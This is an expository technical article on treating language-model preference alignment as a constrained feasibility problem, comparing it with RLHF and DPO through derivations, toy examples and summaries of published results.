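# Preference alignment of language models as an offline feasibility problem, compared with RLHF and DPO

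## Preference data, RLHF, DPO and what a feasibility problem is

Preference alignment is the stage of training at which developers use human judgements of a language model's responses to change what it produces. It comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers. Most developers fit a score to the judgements and train the model to maximise it. Alternatively, they can set requirements first, such as a maximum rate of harmful responses, and then use existing judgements to search for a model that meets them. This kind of search is called a feasibility problem.

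No single work defines the family of methods that treat preference alignment as a feasibility problem. Few of these methods are pure feasibility problems, since most still maximise an objective and add constraints to it. Nearly all of them reuse components of two standard methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO), so this account begins with those two.

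### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A language model gives each prompt $x$ a probability distribution over responses $y$, written $\pi(y\mid x)$ and called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Developers collect preference data by asking a rater which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Each comparison produces a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) lists public datasets including HH-RLHF, with 170,000 chats that each end in two alternative replies, and SHP, with 385,000 preferences between answers that people wrote. The responses in a dataset therefore need not come from the model that will learn from them.

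Turning choices into scores takes a statistical model, and the usual one dates from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta = r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2),$$

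where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent and a lead of 2 about 88 per cent. To estimate the scores, a developer trains a reward model $r_\phi$, typically a language model with a single number as its output, by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. This is ordinary maximum likelihood.

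The Bradley–Terry assumption is strong. If raters choose A over B three times in four, and B over C three times in four, the model implies that they choose A over C nine times in ten. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is one reason why *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) separates optimising general preferences from maximising a reward. Raters also differ from one another, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods which assume uniform preferences bias the model towards the majority's preferences.

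Preference pairs determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt, because adding any quantity $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt leaves the differences between scores for the same prompt unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A requirement such as "the average score must be at least 0.5" therefore has no meaning until someone fixes those constants. Requiring the new model to beat the existing one by 0.5 on average avoids this problem, because the constants cancel.

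### The RLHF objective and its optimum

RLHF starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, and looks for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from $\pi$, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It measures in nats (units of the natural logarithm) how far the policy has moved from the reference, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy would drift towards responses unlike any that raters compared, where the reward model is unreliable, and would collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Xiong, Dong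 and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a policy that maximises a reward for safety alone and tends to decline every question.

The best policy has an exact formula. Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. Since $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the objective becomes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

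The denominator on the right would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then equals $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at $\pi=\pi^*$. Xiong and colleagues call $\pi^*$ the Gibbs policy. It is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its score, so a response with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under $\pi^*$.

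In an invented example, the reference policy refuses with probability 0.2, gives a plain answer with probability 0.5 and gives a fuller but unsafe answer with probability 0.3. Raters who care only about helpfulness score these responses 0, 1 and 2, respectively. At $\beta=1$, the Gibbs policy refuses 5 per cent of the time, answers plainly 36 per cent of the time and answers unsafely 59 per cent of the time. At $\beta=4$, the shares are 15, 48 and 37 per cent, much closer to the reference policy.

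$Z$ is easy to compute for three responses, but for a real model the sum runs over every possible text, so nobody evaluates the formula directly. RLHF instead approaches the optimum by trial and error. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), raises the probability of those that scored well. This takes a lot of computation, and Rafailov and colleagues describe it as often unstable.

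### From the Gibbs policy to DPO

DPO avoids both the reward model and the sampling by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms of the Gibbs policy and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The troublesome $Z(x)$ is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between responses to one prompt. Substituting the expression into that model therefore cancels it:

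$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The probability of a human choice now depends only on the optimal policy and the reference. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ by the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, fit it to the preference pairs by maximum likelihood, and the DPO loss appears:

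$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big],$$

where $h_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the change in a response's log-probability from the reference, and the average runs over the preference pairs. Computing the loss takes four probabilities per pair, those of the two recorded responses under the two policies, and no generation. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and it does so most strongly for pairs that the current policy ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important in practice, since a version without it could make the model degenerate into repetitive text.

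The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF share an optimum if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the trainable policy can represent $\pi^*$, and the preference pairs settle every comparison that matters. Xiong and colleagues argue informally that the last condition would require an infinite dataset covering all prompts and responses. When any of these conditions fails, the two methods can reach different policies. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, add that there is no theoretical guarantee that expected reward rises as the DPO loss falls.

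### Feasibility problems and multipliers

A feasibility problem consists of a set of candidates and a list of constraints. For language models, the candidates are policies, and each constraint takes the form $g_i(\pi)\le 0$, where $g_i$ measures how far the policy exceeds some limit. The task is to find any policy that satisfies every constraint, called a feasible policy, or to show that none exists. All feasible policies count as equally good.

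Treating all feasible policies as equally good is usually too permissive. If the developer in the case above requires only that the unsafe answer have probability at most 0.1, a policy that always refuses is feasible. To exclude such solutions, the developer can keep the constraint and also state a preference among the policies that satisfy it. One option is to choose the feasible policy nearest the reference by minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ subject to $g_i(\pi)\le 0$. Another is to maximise the reward, with or without the RLHF penalty, subject to the same constraints. The table gives the outcome of each task, with the RLHF optimum for comparison.

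| Policy | Refusal | Plain answer | Unsafe answer | Average score | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0 |
| RLHF optimum, β = 1, no constraint | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 1.53 | 0.21 |
| Any feasible policy, e.g. constant refusal | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Nearest feasible policy | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Maximum of the RLHF objective under the constraint, β = 1 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

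The nearest feasible policy reduces the unsafe answer's probability to the limit and keeps the ratio of refusals to plain answers unchanged. Maximising the RLHF objective under the constraint moves most of the freed probability to the plain answer, because raters scored it above a refusal. Both policies satisfy the constraint, so the choice between them depends on how much the developer trusts the scores.

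Algorithms usually handle a constraint by subtracting a penalty from the objective for each unit of the restricted quantity. The size of this penalty per unit is the constraint's multiplier. If the multiplier is too small, the best policy still breaks the limit, and if it is too large, the policy gives up more of the original objective than the limit requires. The right multiplier is the one at which the best policy just meets the limit, or zero if the policy would meet the limit without a penalty. For the last row of the table, it is about 2.55. Subtracting 2.55 from the unsafe answer's score of 2 and computing the ordinary Gibbs policy with the new score gives the probabilities shown. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best attainable value of the original objective rises as the limit is relaxed, so raising the limit from 10 to 11 per cent would increase that value by roughly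 0.0255.

In this view, RLHF already has a multiplier, $\beta$. A developer who capped the divergence at the 0.21 nats in the table and maximised the score would have reached the same policy as one who set $\beta=1$. The difference is in what the developer chooses in advance. With a penalty, the developer sets the multiplier and finds out afterwards how far the model moved, or how often it misbehaves, whereas with a constraint the developer sets the limit and the algorithm has to find the multiplier.

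The difference matters more when constraints conflict. Suppose the example also requires an average score of at least 1.2. With the unsafe answer capped at 10 per cent, the highest possible average is $0.9\times1+0.1\times2=1.1$, so no policy satisfies both constraints. A feasibility method should report this. Training with two fixed penalties would return some compromise for any choice of weights, without indicating that the constraints are incompatible.

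Some familiar losses amount to feasibility problems, though they aren't called that. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, write the losses of several methods as a function $f(z)$ of the margin $z$, the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. DPO uses $f(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, which keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero. The SLiC method uses $f(z)=\max(0,1-z)$, which is zero for any margin of at least 1. Driving the SLiC loss to zero on every pair therefore means finding a policy that satisfies the constraint $z \ge 1$ for each pair, which is a feasibility problem.

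The example assumed that the developer knows which answers are unsafe. In practice, the function $g_i$ is also estimated from human judgements, often through a second learned score, so a policy can satisfy the estimated constraint while violating the real one. Any guarantee has to account for this gap, and how it can do so depends on which data the method may use.

### Two meanings of "offline"

Alignment researchers use "offline" for two different restrictions. The first is that nobody labels new responses after training begins. The second is that the algorithm does not learn from responses generated by the policy it is training. A method can observe either restriction without the other, and researchers are inconsistent about which one they mean.

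Xiong and colleagues define offline learning as learning from a dataset collected beforehand "without further interactions with the human". PPO on a reward model fitted once is therefore offline, and they use the term "offline PPO", although PPO generates responses throughout training. *Humanline* (2025) uses the same term for a different method, a form of PPO whose training data never change. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), by Tang, Guo and colleagues, calls a method online when its responses come from the current policy, so RLHF on a fixed reward model is online. It is also online under the definition in Gao and colleagues' survey, which requires that a method can query human preferences, or an approximation of them such as a reward model, during training. *BPO* (2024) also distinguishes online data, which come from intermediate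 versions of the policy, from on-policy data, which come from the version currently being trained.

In language generation, one of the two restrictions can apply without the other. A robot that learns only from recorded data cannot try out a new movement, because its data do not show how the world would respond. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, observes that a language model does not have this problem, because producing a token only adds it to the text. A laboratory with a fixed set of labels can therefore generate as many new responses as its computing budget allows. It cannot generate people's opinions of those responses, so it uses a reward model as a substitute.

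Giving up sampling has different consequences from giving up new labels. Without sampling, an algorithm has to estimate how often the current policy produces an unsafe answer by reweighting recorded responses from some other policy, and Richemond and colleagues warn that such weights can have high variance. With sampling but no new labels, it can measure that rate to any precision, but it has to rely on the learned score to decide which answers are unsafe. Tang and colleagues stress that online RLHF trains its reward model on the same preference pairs that an offline method would use, so sampling from the policy adds no information about what people want.

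| Method | New human labels during training | Policy sampled during training |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF on a fixed reward model | No | Yes |
| DPO | No | No |
| Iterative DPO | Only if people label the new pairs | Yes, between rounds |
| RLHF with fresh labels | Yes | Yes |

Iterative DPO trains a model on a set of preference pairs, has it generate new responses, has a person or a model rank them, and then trains again. Lanchantin and colleagues vary how often this happens by changing $s$, the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. An infinite $s$ is ordinary DPO, and $s=1$ is fully online. Their labels came from a fixed reward model or, for mathematics, an automatic answer checker, so even their fully online runs used no new human judgements.

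RLHF with fresh labels runs in repeated rounds. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a version in which each round samples a prompt, draws two responses from the current policy, obtains a preference between them, adds the pair to the dataset, refits the reward model on all data so far and retrains the policy. Xiong and colleagues report that Anthropic and Meta typically ran such rounds weekly, with crowdworkers talking to the newest model; for Llama 2, Meta began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the mixture throughout.

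The feasibility formulations published between 2020 and 2026 start from existing human judgements, though some also sample the policy during training. A developer who writes down requirements before training may be able to state afterwards whether the model meets them, with what confidence and under which assumptions, or to learn that no model could. But the requirements concern the trained model's responses, and people judged responses from another source. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) formally defines offline RLHF as a setting where all logged responses come from the initial policy and the fitted model has no influence on them. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) describes offline methods as fundamentally limited to behaviour that the initial model and the data support well, a limit that depends on what statisticians call coverage.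 The question for the comparison is therefore which guarantees a developer gains by writing down the requirements first, and which the developer loses by collecting no new data.

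## Finding the closest policy that meets stated requirements

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, developed an early method for finding the feasible policy closest to the reference. They treated controlling a language model as a constraint satisfaction problem over its whole output distribution, and chose the solution with the least KL divergence from the original model. Their method has no reward to maximise, so it is closer to a pure feasibility problem than most of its successors.

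### Requirements as averages

Each requirement fixes the average of a feature. A feature $\phi_i$ is a function that gives every text a number, such as 1 if the text is about sport and 0 if it isn't, and the constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\phi_i(y)]=\mu_i .$$

If the feature takes only the values 0 and 1 and the target is 1, every output must have the property. Khalifa and colleagues call this a pointwise constraint. A distributional constraint has some other target, for example that half of all outputs mention a woman. Maximising a reward cannot meet such a constraint by itself, because a reward for mentioning women pushes the share towards 100 per cent and a penalty pushes it towards zero. The features Khalifa and colleagues used were the presence of a word, the presence of any word from a list, or the label given by an existing classifier. None of their requirements came from preference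 pairs, though a score learned from human judgements could also be used as a feature.

The closest policy has an explicit formula, which they took from a 2004 tutorial by the information theorists Imre Csiszár and Paul Shields:

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\mathbb{1}[y\in S]\,\exp\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(y)\Big).$$

Here $S$ is the set of texts to which at least one feasible policy gives positive probability, and each $\lambda_i$ is the multiplier of one constraint. The formula gives the unique solution if the set of possible texts is finite, the reference policy gives each of them positive probability, and at least one feasible policy exists. Apart from the restriction to $S$, it is a Gibbs policy with $\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i$ in place of $r/\beta$. If all the constraints are pointwise, the exponential is the same for every text in $S$ and cancels in the normalization. The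 solution is then the reference policy with the texts outside $S$ removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one.

### An example with three responses

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A safety score gives A 0 and gives B and C 1. The developer requires a mean safety of at least 0.8, and the reference policy reaches only 0.5, so the nearest feasible policy will sit exactly on the limit. Its multiplier solves

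$$\frac{0.5\,e^{\lambda}}{0.5+0.5\,e^{\lambda}}=0.8,$$

which gives $e^\lambda=4$ and $\lambda=\ln 4\approx1.386$. B and C become four times as probable relative to A, and after normalisation the policy is 0.2, 0.48 and 0.32. Its KL divergence from the reference is $0.2\ln0.4+0.8\ln1.6\approx0.193$ nats. B and C keep their ratio of three to two, since the requirement gives no reason to disturb it.

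Other policies also meet the requirement exactly, such as one that gives A 0.2, B 0.8 and C nothing. That policy is 0.601 nats from the reference and 0.409 nats from the solution, and $0.601\approx0.409+0.193$, up to rounding. The sum always works out, and Khalifa and colleagues call this the Pythagorean identity:

$$\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,\pi^*)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

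for every policy $c$ that meets the constraints. The reason is short. Subtracting the two divergences that involve $c$ leaves the average under $c$ of $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which equals $\lambda$ times the mean safety of $c$, less a constant. All policies with a mean safety of 0.8 share that value, including $\pi^*$ itself. It follows that $\pi^*$ is the closest of them, and that any other choice costs exactly its own distance from $\pi^*$ in addition. For a policy that exceeds 0.8 the left-hand side is at least as large as the right.

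RLHF can produce the same policy. With the safety score as its reward and $\beta=1/1.386\approx0.72$, its optimum is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{s/\beta}$, which again multiplies the odds of B and C by four. The two methods give different results when the reference policy changes, because RLHF fixes the KL penalty coefficient and the constrained method fixes the minimum mean safety. If a worse reference policy gives A a probability of 0.8, RLHF with $\beta=0.72$ reaches a mean safety of only 0.5, while the constrained method raises its multiplier to $\ln16\approx2.77$ and still reaches 0.8.

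| Required mean safety | Multiplier | A, B, C | KL from reference (nats) | Equivalent β in RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.28, 0.43, 0.29 | 0.10 | 1.06 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.20, 0.48, 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.10, 0.54, 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.69 | 0 |

Khalifa and colleagues contrast their approach with RLHF in the pointwise case, shown in the last row. For any positive $\beta$, the RLHF optimum gives some probability to every text that the reference policy could produce, including the forbidden ones, so it never meets a pointwise constraint exactly.

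### Training a network towards the solution

For a real model, the multipliers have to be estimated from samples. Khalifa and colleagues draw a large batch of texts from the original model, give each text $y$ the weight $e^{\lambda\cdot\phi(y)}$, and compute the weighted average of every feature. This estimates the averages under the reweighted policy for any $\lambda$ without generating new texts. Gradient descent then adjusts $\lambda$ until the squared distance between the estimated averages and the targets falls below 0.01.

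The solution $\pi^*$ is now a formula that scores whole texts, but it can't be sampled from directly because a language model writes one token at a time. The second step trains an ordinary network $\pi_\theta$ to approximate it by minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. The algorithm draws texts from a proposal distribution $q$, which begins as the original model, and raises the log-probability of each text $y$ in proportion to its unnormalised target probability divided by $q(y)$. At intervals, it estimates whether $\pi_\theta$ is closer to $\pi^*$ than $q$ is, and if so, makes $\pi_\theta$ the new proposal. This "KL-adaptive" step matters most when the required property is rare. If only one text in 10,000 contains the word "Vampire", the original model produces very few useful training examples. In the paper's experiments, versions with the adaptive step converged faster than those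 without it, and the difference was larger for rarer words.

The method therefore samples from the policy during training, or at least from recent copies of it. Like RLHF with a fixed reward model, it is offline only in the sense that it needs no new human labels.

Khalifa and colleagues first ran 17 pointwise experiments on GPT-2, OpenAI's small 2019 language model. They compared their method with plain reward maximisation and with an early form of RLHF that used PPO and a KL penalty. Plain maximisation satisfied the constraints quickly but degenerated into repetition. PPO with the penalty satisfied them slightly more often than the constrained method, but its training was less stable and its outputs less varied. When the constraint required text that a classifier would rate "very positive", 4,418 of 10,000 samples from the PPO model were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting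 journalism, and another 3,560 were a second sentence.

The experiments with distributional constraints had no such baselines. They started from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Only about 7 per cent of the biographies it generated were about women. The constraints specified various mixtures of gender and profession.

| Constraints imposed together | Target (%) | Before (%) | After (%) |
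|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 | 7.4 | 36.7 |
| Art, science, business, sports | 40, 40, 10, 10 | 10.9, 1.5, 10.9, 19.5 | 31.6, 20.1, 10.2, 11.9 |
| Women; all in sports | 50; 100 | 7.4; 17.5 | 31.9; 92.9 |
| Women; all in art | 50; 100 | 7.4; 11.4 | 36.6; 88.6 |
| Women; all in business | 50; 100 | 7.4; 10.1 | 37.7; 82.4 |
| Women; all in science | 50; 100 | 7.4; 1.2 | 28.8; 74.7 |

(The paper's text gives 35.6 per cent for the first result, but its table gives 36.7.) Every share moved in the right direction, and the two reductions nearly reached their targets, but the increases fell well short. The theorem applies to $\pi^*$, which meets the constraints up to the error in fitting the multipliers, but not to the network that imitates $\pi^*$. The distance the network has to move seems to matter. Deleting every biography outside one profession moves the policy at least $-\ln q$ nats from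 the original, where $q$ is the profession's original share. This distance is 1.7 nats for sports, 2.2 for art, 2.3 for business and 4.4 for science, and the success rates in the last four rows fall as it grows.

Part of the difficulty may lie in the network and not in the training algorithm. Khalifa and colleagues tested this by drawing a million texts from GPT-2, keeping the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and fine-tuning the model on them with ordinary supervised training. The checkpoint with the best loss on held-out texts used the word in only 56 per cent of its outputs. Later checkpoints used it more often, but by then the model was memorising its training texts, which moved it further from the original model than the constraint required.

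### Proving that no policy is feasible

The formula for the closest policy assumes that a feasible policy exists. This is easy to check for one requirement. For example, a mean safety of 0.8 is achievable whenever some response scores at least 0.8. Several requirements may each be achievable alone but not together.

Now the three responses also have helpfulness scores of 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, and a policy must average at least 0.7 on helpfulness as well as at least 0.8 on safety. Each policy has a pair of averages, (safety, helpfulness). Choosing between two policies with a fair coin gives the midpoint of their pairs, and a biased coin gives any other point on the line between them, so the achievable pairs form a convex set. Here that set is the triangle with corners at (0, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 0). The pairs that meet both requirements fill a corner region, which is also convex.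 If the two sets do not overlap, a straight line separates them, and the direction of that line supplies a proof that no policy meets both requirements.

Weight safety by one third and helpfulness by two thirds. The weighted scores of A, B and C are then 0.667, 0.667 and 0.333. No policy can average more than its best response, so no policy exceeds 0.667. A policy that met both requirements would have a weighted average of at least $0.8/3+1.4/3=0.733$. Hence no such policy exists, and anyone can verify this from the two weights without searching through policies. The general rule, with $s(y)$ for the vector of scores and $\tau$ for the vector of thresholds, is that the requirements are infeasible exactly when some non-negative weights $w$ satisfy

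$$\max_y\, w\cdot s(y)\;<\;w\cdot\tau .$$

The weights must be non-negative because overshooting a threshold is allowed, and a negative weight would penalize overshooting. The rule is exact for a finite set of responses, and it extends to many prompts by taking the maximum for each prompt and averaging these maxima.

The same weights determine how the multiplier method fails. An algorithm that raises the multipliers while the requirements are unmet will increase them without limit, in a ratio of one to two, because the gap of 0.067 never closes. Khalifa and colleagues' fitting procedure would do worse, because it could stop and return multipliers as though the targets were attainable. The achievable pair nearest to (0.8, 0.7) is (0.76, 0.62), and the squared distance between them is 0.008, which is within the procedure's tolerance of 0.01.

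For a real language model, the maximum is over every possible text, so nobody can compute it. Searching through sampled responses can suggest that requirements conflict, but proving it requires an upper bound on the weighted score of all texts, including unsampled ones. The test also relies on the scores being accurate. If a nonsense string scores high enough on both safety and helpfulness, the requirements are formally feasible, because a policy that always outputs that string satisfies them.

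### Blackwell approachability

In 1956 the statistician David Blackwell answered a version of this question for a game that two players repeat indefinitely. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) gives a modern statement of it. In each round, a Learner chooses an action $a$ and an opponent called Nature chooses an action $b$, which produces a vector of payoffs $f(a,b)$. The Learner wants the running average of these vectors to approach a target set $T$, whatever Nature does. The set is called approachable if the Learner has a strategy that ensures this.

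Blackwell proved that a closed convex target set is approachable if and only if, for every direction $u$, the Learner has an action $a$ such that

$$\langle u,f(a,b)\rangle\le\sup_{z\in T}\langle u,z\rangle\quad\text{for every }b.$$

In words, the Learner can keep the next payoff on the target set's side of any straight boundary that touches the set. The proof gives an algorithm. After each round, the Learner finds the point of the target set nearest to the current average payoff and takes the boundary through that point, perpendicular to the line from the point to the average. It then plays an action that keeps the next payoff on the target set's side of this boundary. After $n$ rounds the average is within $2L/\sqrt n$ of the target set, where $L$ is the greatest length a payoff vector can have.

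If Nature has only one possible action, there is no opponent and $b$ drops out of the condition. Let the Learner's actions be responses, let the payoffs be their scores, and let $T$ contain the score vectors that meet all the thresholds. Because $T$ has no upper limit, the right-hand side is infinite for any direction with a positive component, and the condition holds automatically. The remaining directions have the form $u=-w$ with non-negative $w$, and for them the condition becomes $\max_y w\cdot s(y)\ge w\cdot\tau$, which is the feasibility test again. An opponent makes the condition stricter. If users can choose the prompts, the Learner needs actions that work for every prompt they might send, and a policy that meets the thresholds on a fixed mix of prompts may fail against a user who sends only the hardest ones.

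In the three-response example, with the safety threshold kept at 0.8, the helpfulness threshold can be at most 0.6, so we lower it to that value. Starting from an average of zero, the algorithm plays B, which leaves average helpfulness 0.1 below its threshold. It then plays A, which leaves average safety 0.3 short, and then B three times, if it breaks ties between B and C in favour of B. After five rounds the average is exactly (0.8, 0.6). The frequencies of play therefore give a feasible policy, which chooses A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. This run happens to finish quickly. With $L\approx1.12$, the general guarantee ensures a distance of at most 0.01 only after 50,000 rounds.

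Researchers have proposed approachability for aligning language models to several objectives at once, but the theorem does not carry over to neural networks. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, points out that it assumes a convex target set and exact best responses, whereas practical alignment optimises a non-convex neural policy with an approximate, learned estimate of value. A list of thresholds does define a convex target, so for feasibility problems the difficulty lies with the policy. Averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour, and although choosing a network at random for each request does, it requires storing and serving the networks from every round. Each "action" in the algorithm would also be a full training run to maximise some weighting of the scores, which training achieves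 only approximately. Lee and colleagues do consider a Learner who occasionally plays a bad action, but a trained network may fall short in every round. Paxton lists approachability guarantees for such policies as an open problem.

### How much reward a KL budget allows

Requirements can also conflict with staying close to the reference policy. The policies within a given KL divergence of the reference form a convex set too, so a limit on KL divergence can be added as another constraint. This limit excludes the policy that outputs only high-scoring nonsense, and it determines how high the average score can be.

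Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, show that the policy with the highest expected reward within the budget is unique and is again a reweighted reference policy, with the reweighting just strong enough to use the whole budget. In the three-response example, the highest mean safety within a budget of 0.1 nats is about 0.72, so a requirement of 0.8 within that budget is infeasible, although each requirement can be met separately. Yang and colleagues also prove that any policy within the budget whose reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best lies within $\alpha\epsilon$ nats of the best policy, where $\alpha$ is the multiplier on the reward. Here $\alpha$ is 0.94, so two methods that stay within 0.1 nats and nearly reach 0.72 produce nearly the same policy.

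For a real model, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate the limit before any training. They start from an exact expression for the gain in expected reward from the reference policy to the RLHF optimum $\pi^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]=\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big].$$

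Writing the reward as $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant and averaging it under each policy shows that the gain in average reward is $\beta$ times the sum of the two KL divergences between the policies, one in each direction. In the example, the divergences are 0.193 and 0.223 and $\beta$ is 0.72, which gives a gain of 0.3, the rise from 0.5 to 0.8. Earlier work described the gain as proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. For a score between 0 and 1, that approach gives an upper bound of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is close to the true gain at 0.1 nats (0.224 against 0.22) but too high at 0.69 nats (0.59 against 0.5).

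The expression still involves $\pi^*$, which nobody has before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrite it in terms of the reference policy alone. Draw $n$ responses from the reference policy, score them, and give response $i$ the weight $w_i=e^{r_i/\beta}$. Then

$$\widehat{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]}=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\widehat{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]}-\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i w_i\Big).$$

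Khalifa and colleagues used the same reweighting to fit their multipliers. If ten samples in the example contain five As, three Bs and two Cs, the weights at $\beta=0.72$ are 1 for each A and 4 for each of the others, the estimated score is $20/25=0.8$, and the estimated divergence is $1.386\times0.8-\ln2.5\approx0.193$. Repeating the calculation for many values of $\beta$ traces the curve of reachable reward against KL divergence. A developer can then check whether a reward threshold is reachable within a divergence budget without training anything.

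In the paper's experiments, the estimates usually converged within a thousand samples per prompt. They converged more slowly when $\beta$ was small, because a few high-scoring samples then carry nearly all the weight. The weighted average also cannot exceed the best score in the sample, so a threshold may look unreachable only because the responses needed to meet it are too rare to appear in the sample.

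They then compared this limit with three practical methods. PPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) both train the model by reinforcement learning, and GRPO compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt. Best-of-N involves no training. For each prompt, it draws $N$ responses from the original model and returns the highest-scoring one. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, with a one-billion-parameter model, and responding safely to prompts designed to elicit harm, with a seven-billion-parameter model. Best-of-N, with $N$ as high as 10,000, lay on or near the limit at every KL divergence. PPO and GRPO stayed substantially below it throughout, even in the best runs from an extensive search over settings. They left out DPO because it has no explicit reward model.

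The example suggests why best-of-N does so well. Best-of-2 returns A only when both draws are A, so its mean safety is 0.75, at 0.13 nats. Best-of-3 reaches 0.875, at 0.32 nats. Both points lie exactly on the curve, because picking the safer response and breaking ties at random doesn't change the ratio of B to C. Neither is exactly 0.8, since $N$ has to be a whole number. Yang and colleagues had already proved that best-of-N and the optimal policy become equivalent for long texts, but only for a model that chooses each token independently and a reward that is a sum over tokens. The 2026 measurements used real models, but only two. Best-of-N also has to generate $N$ responses for every request.

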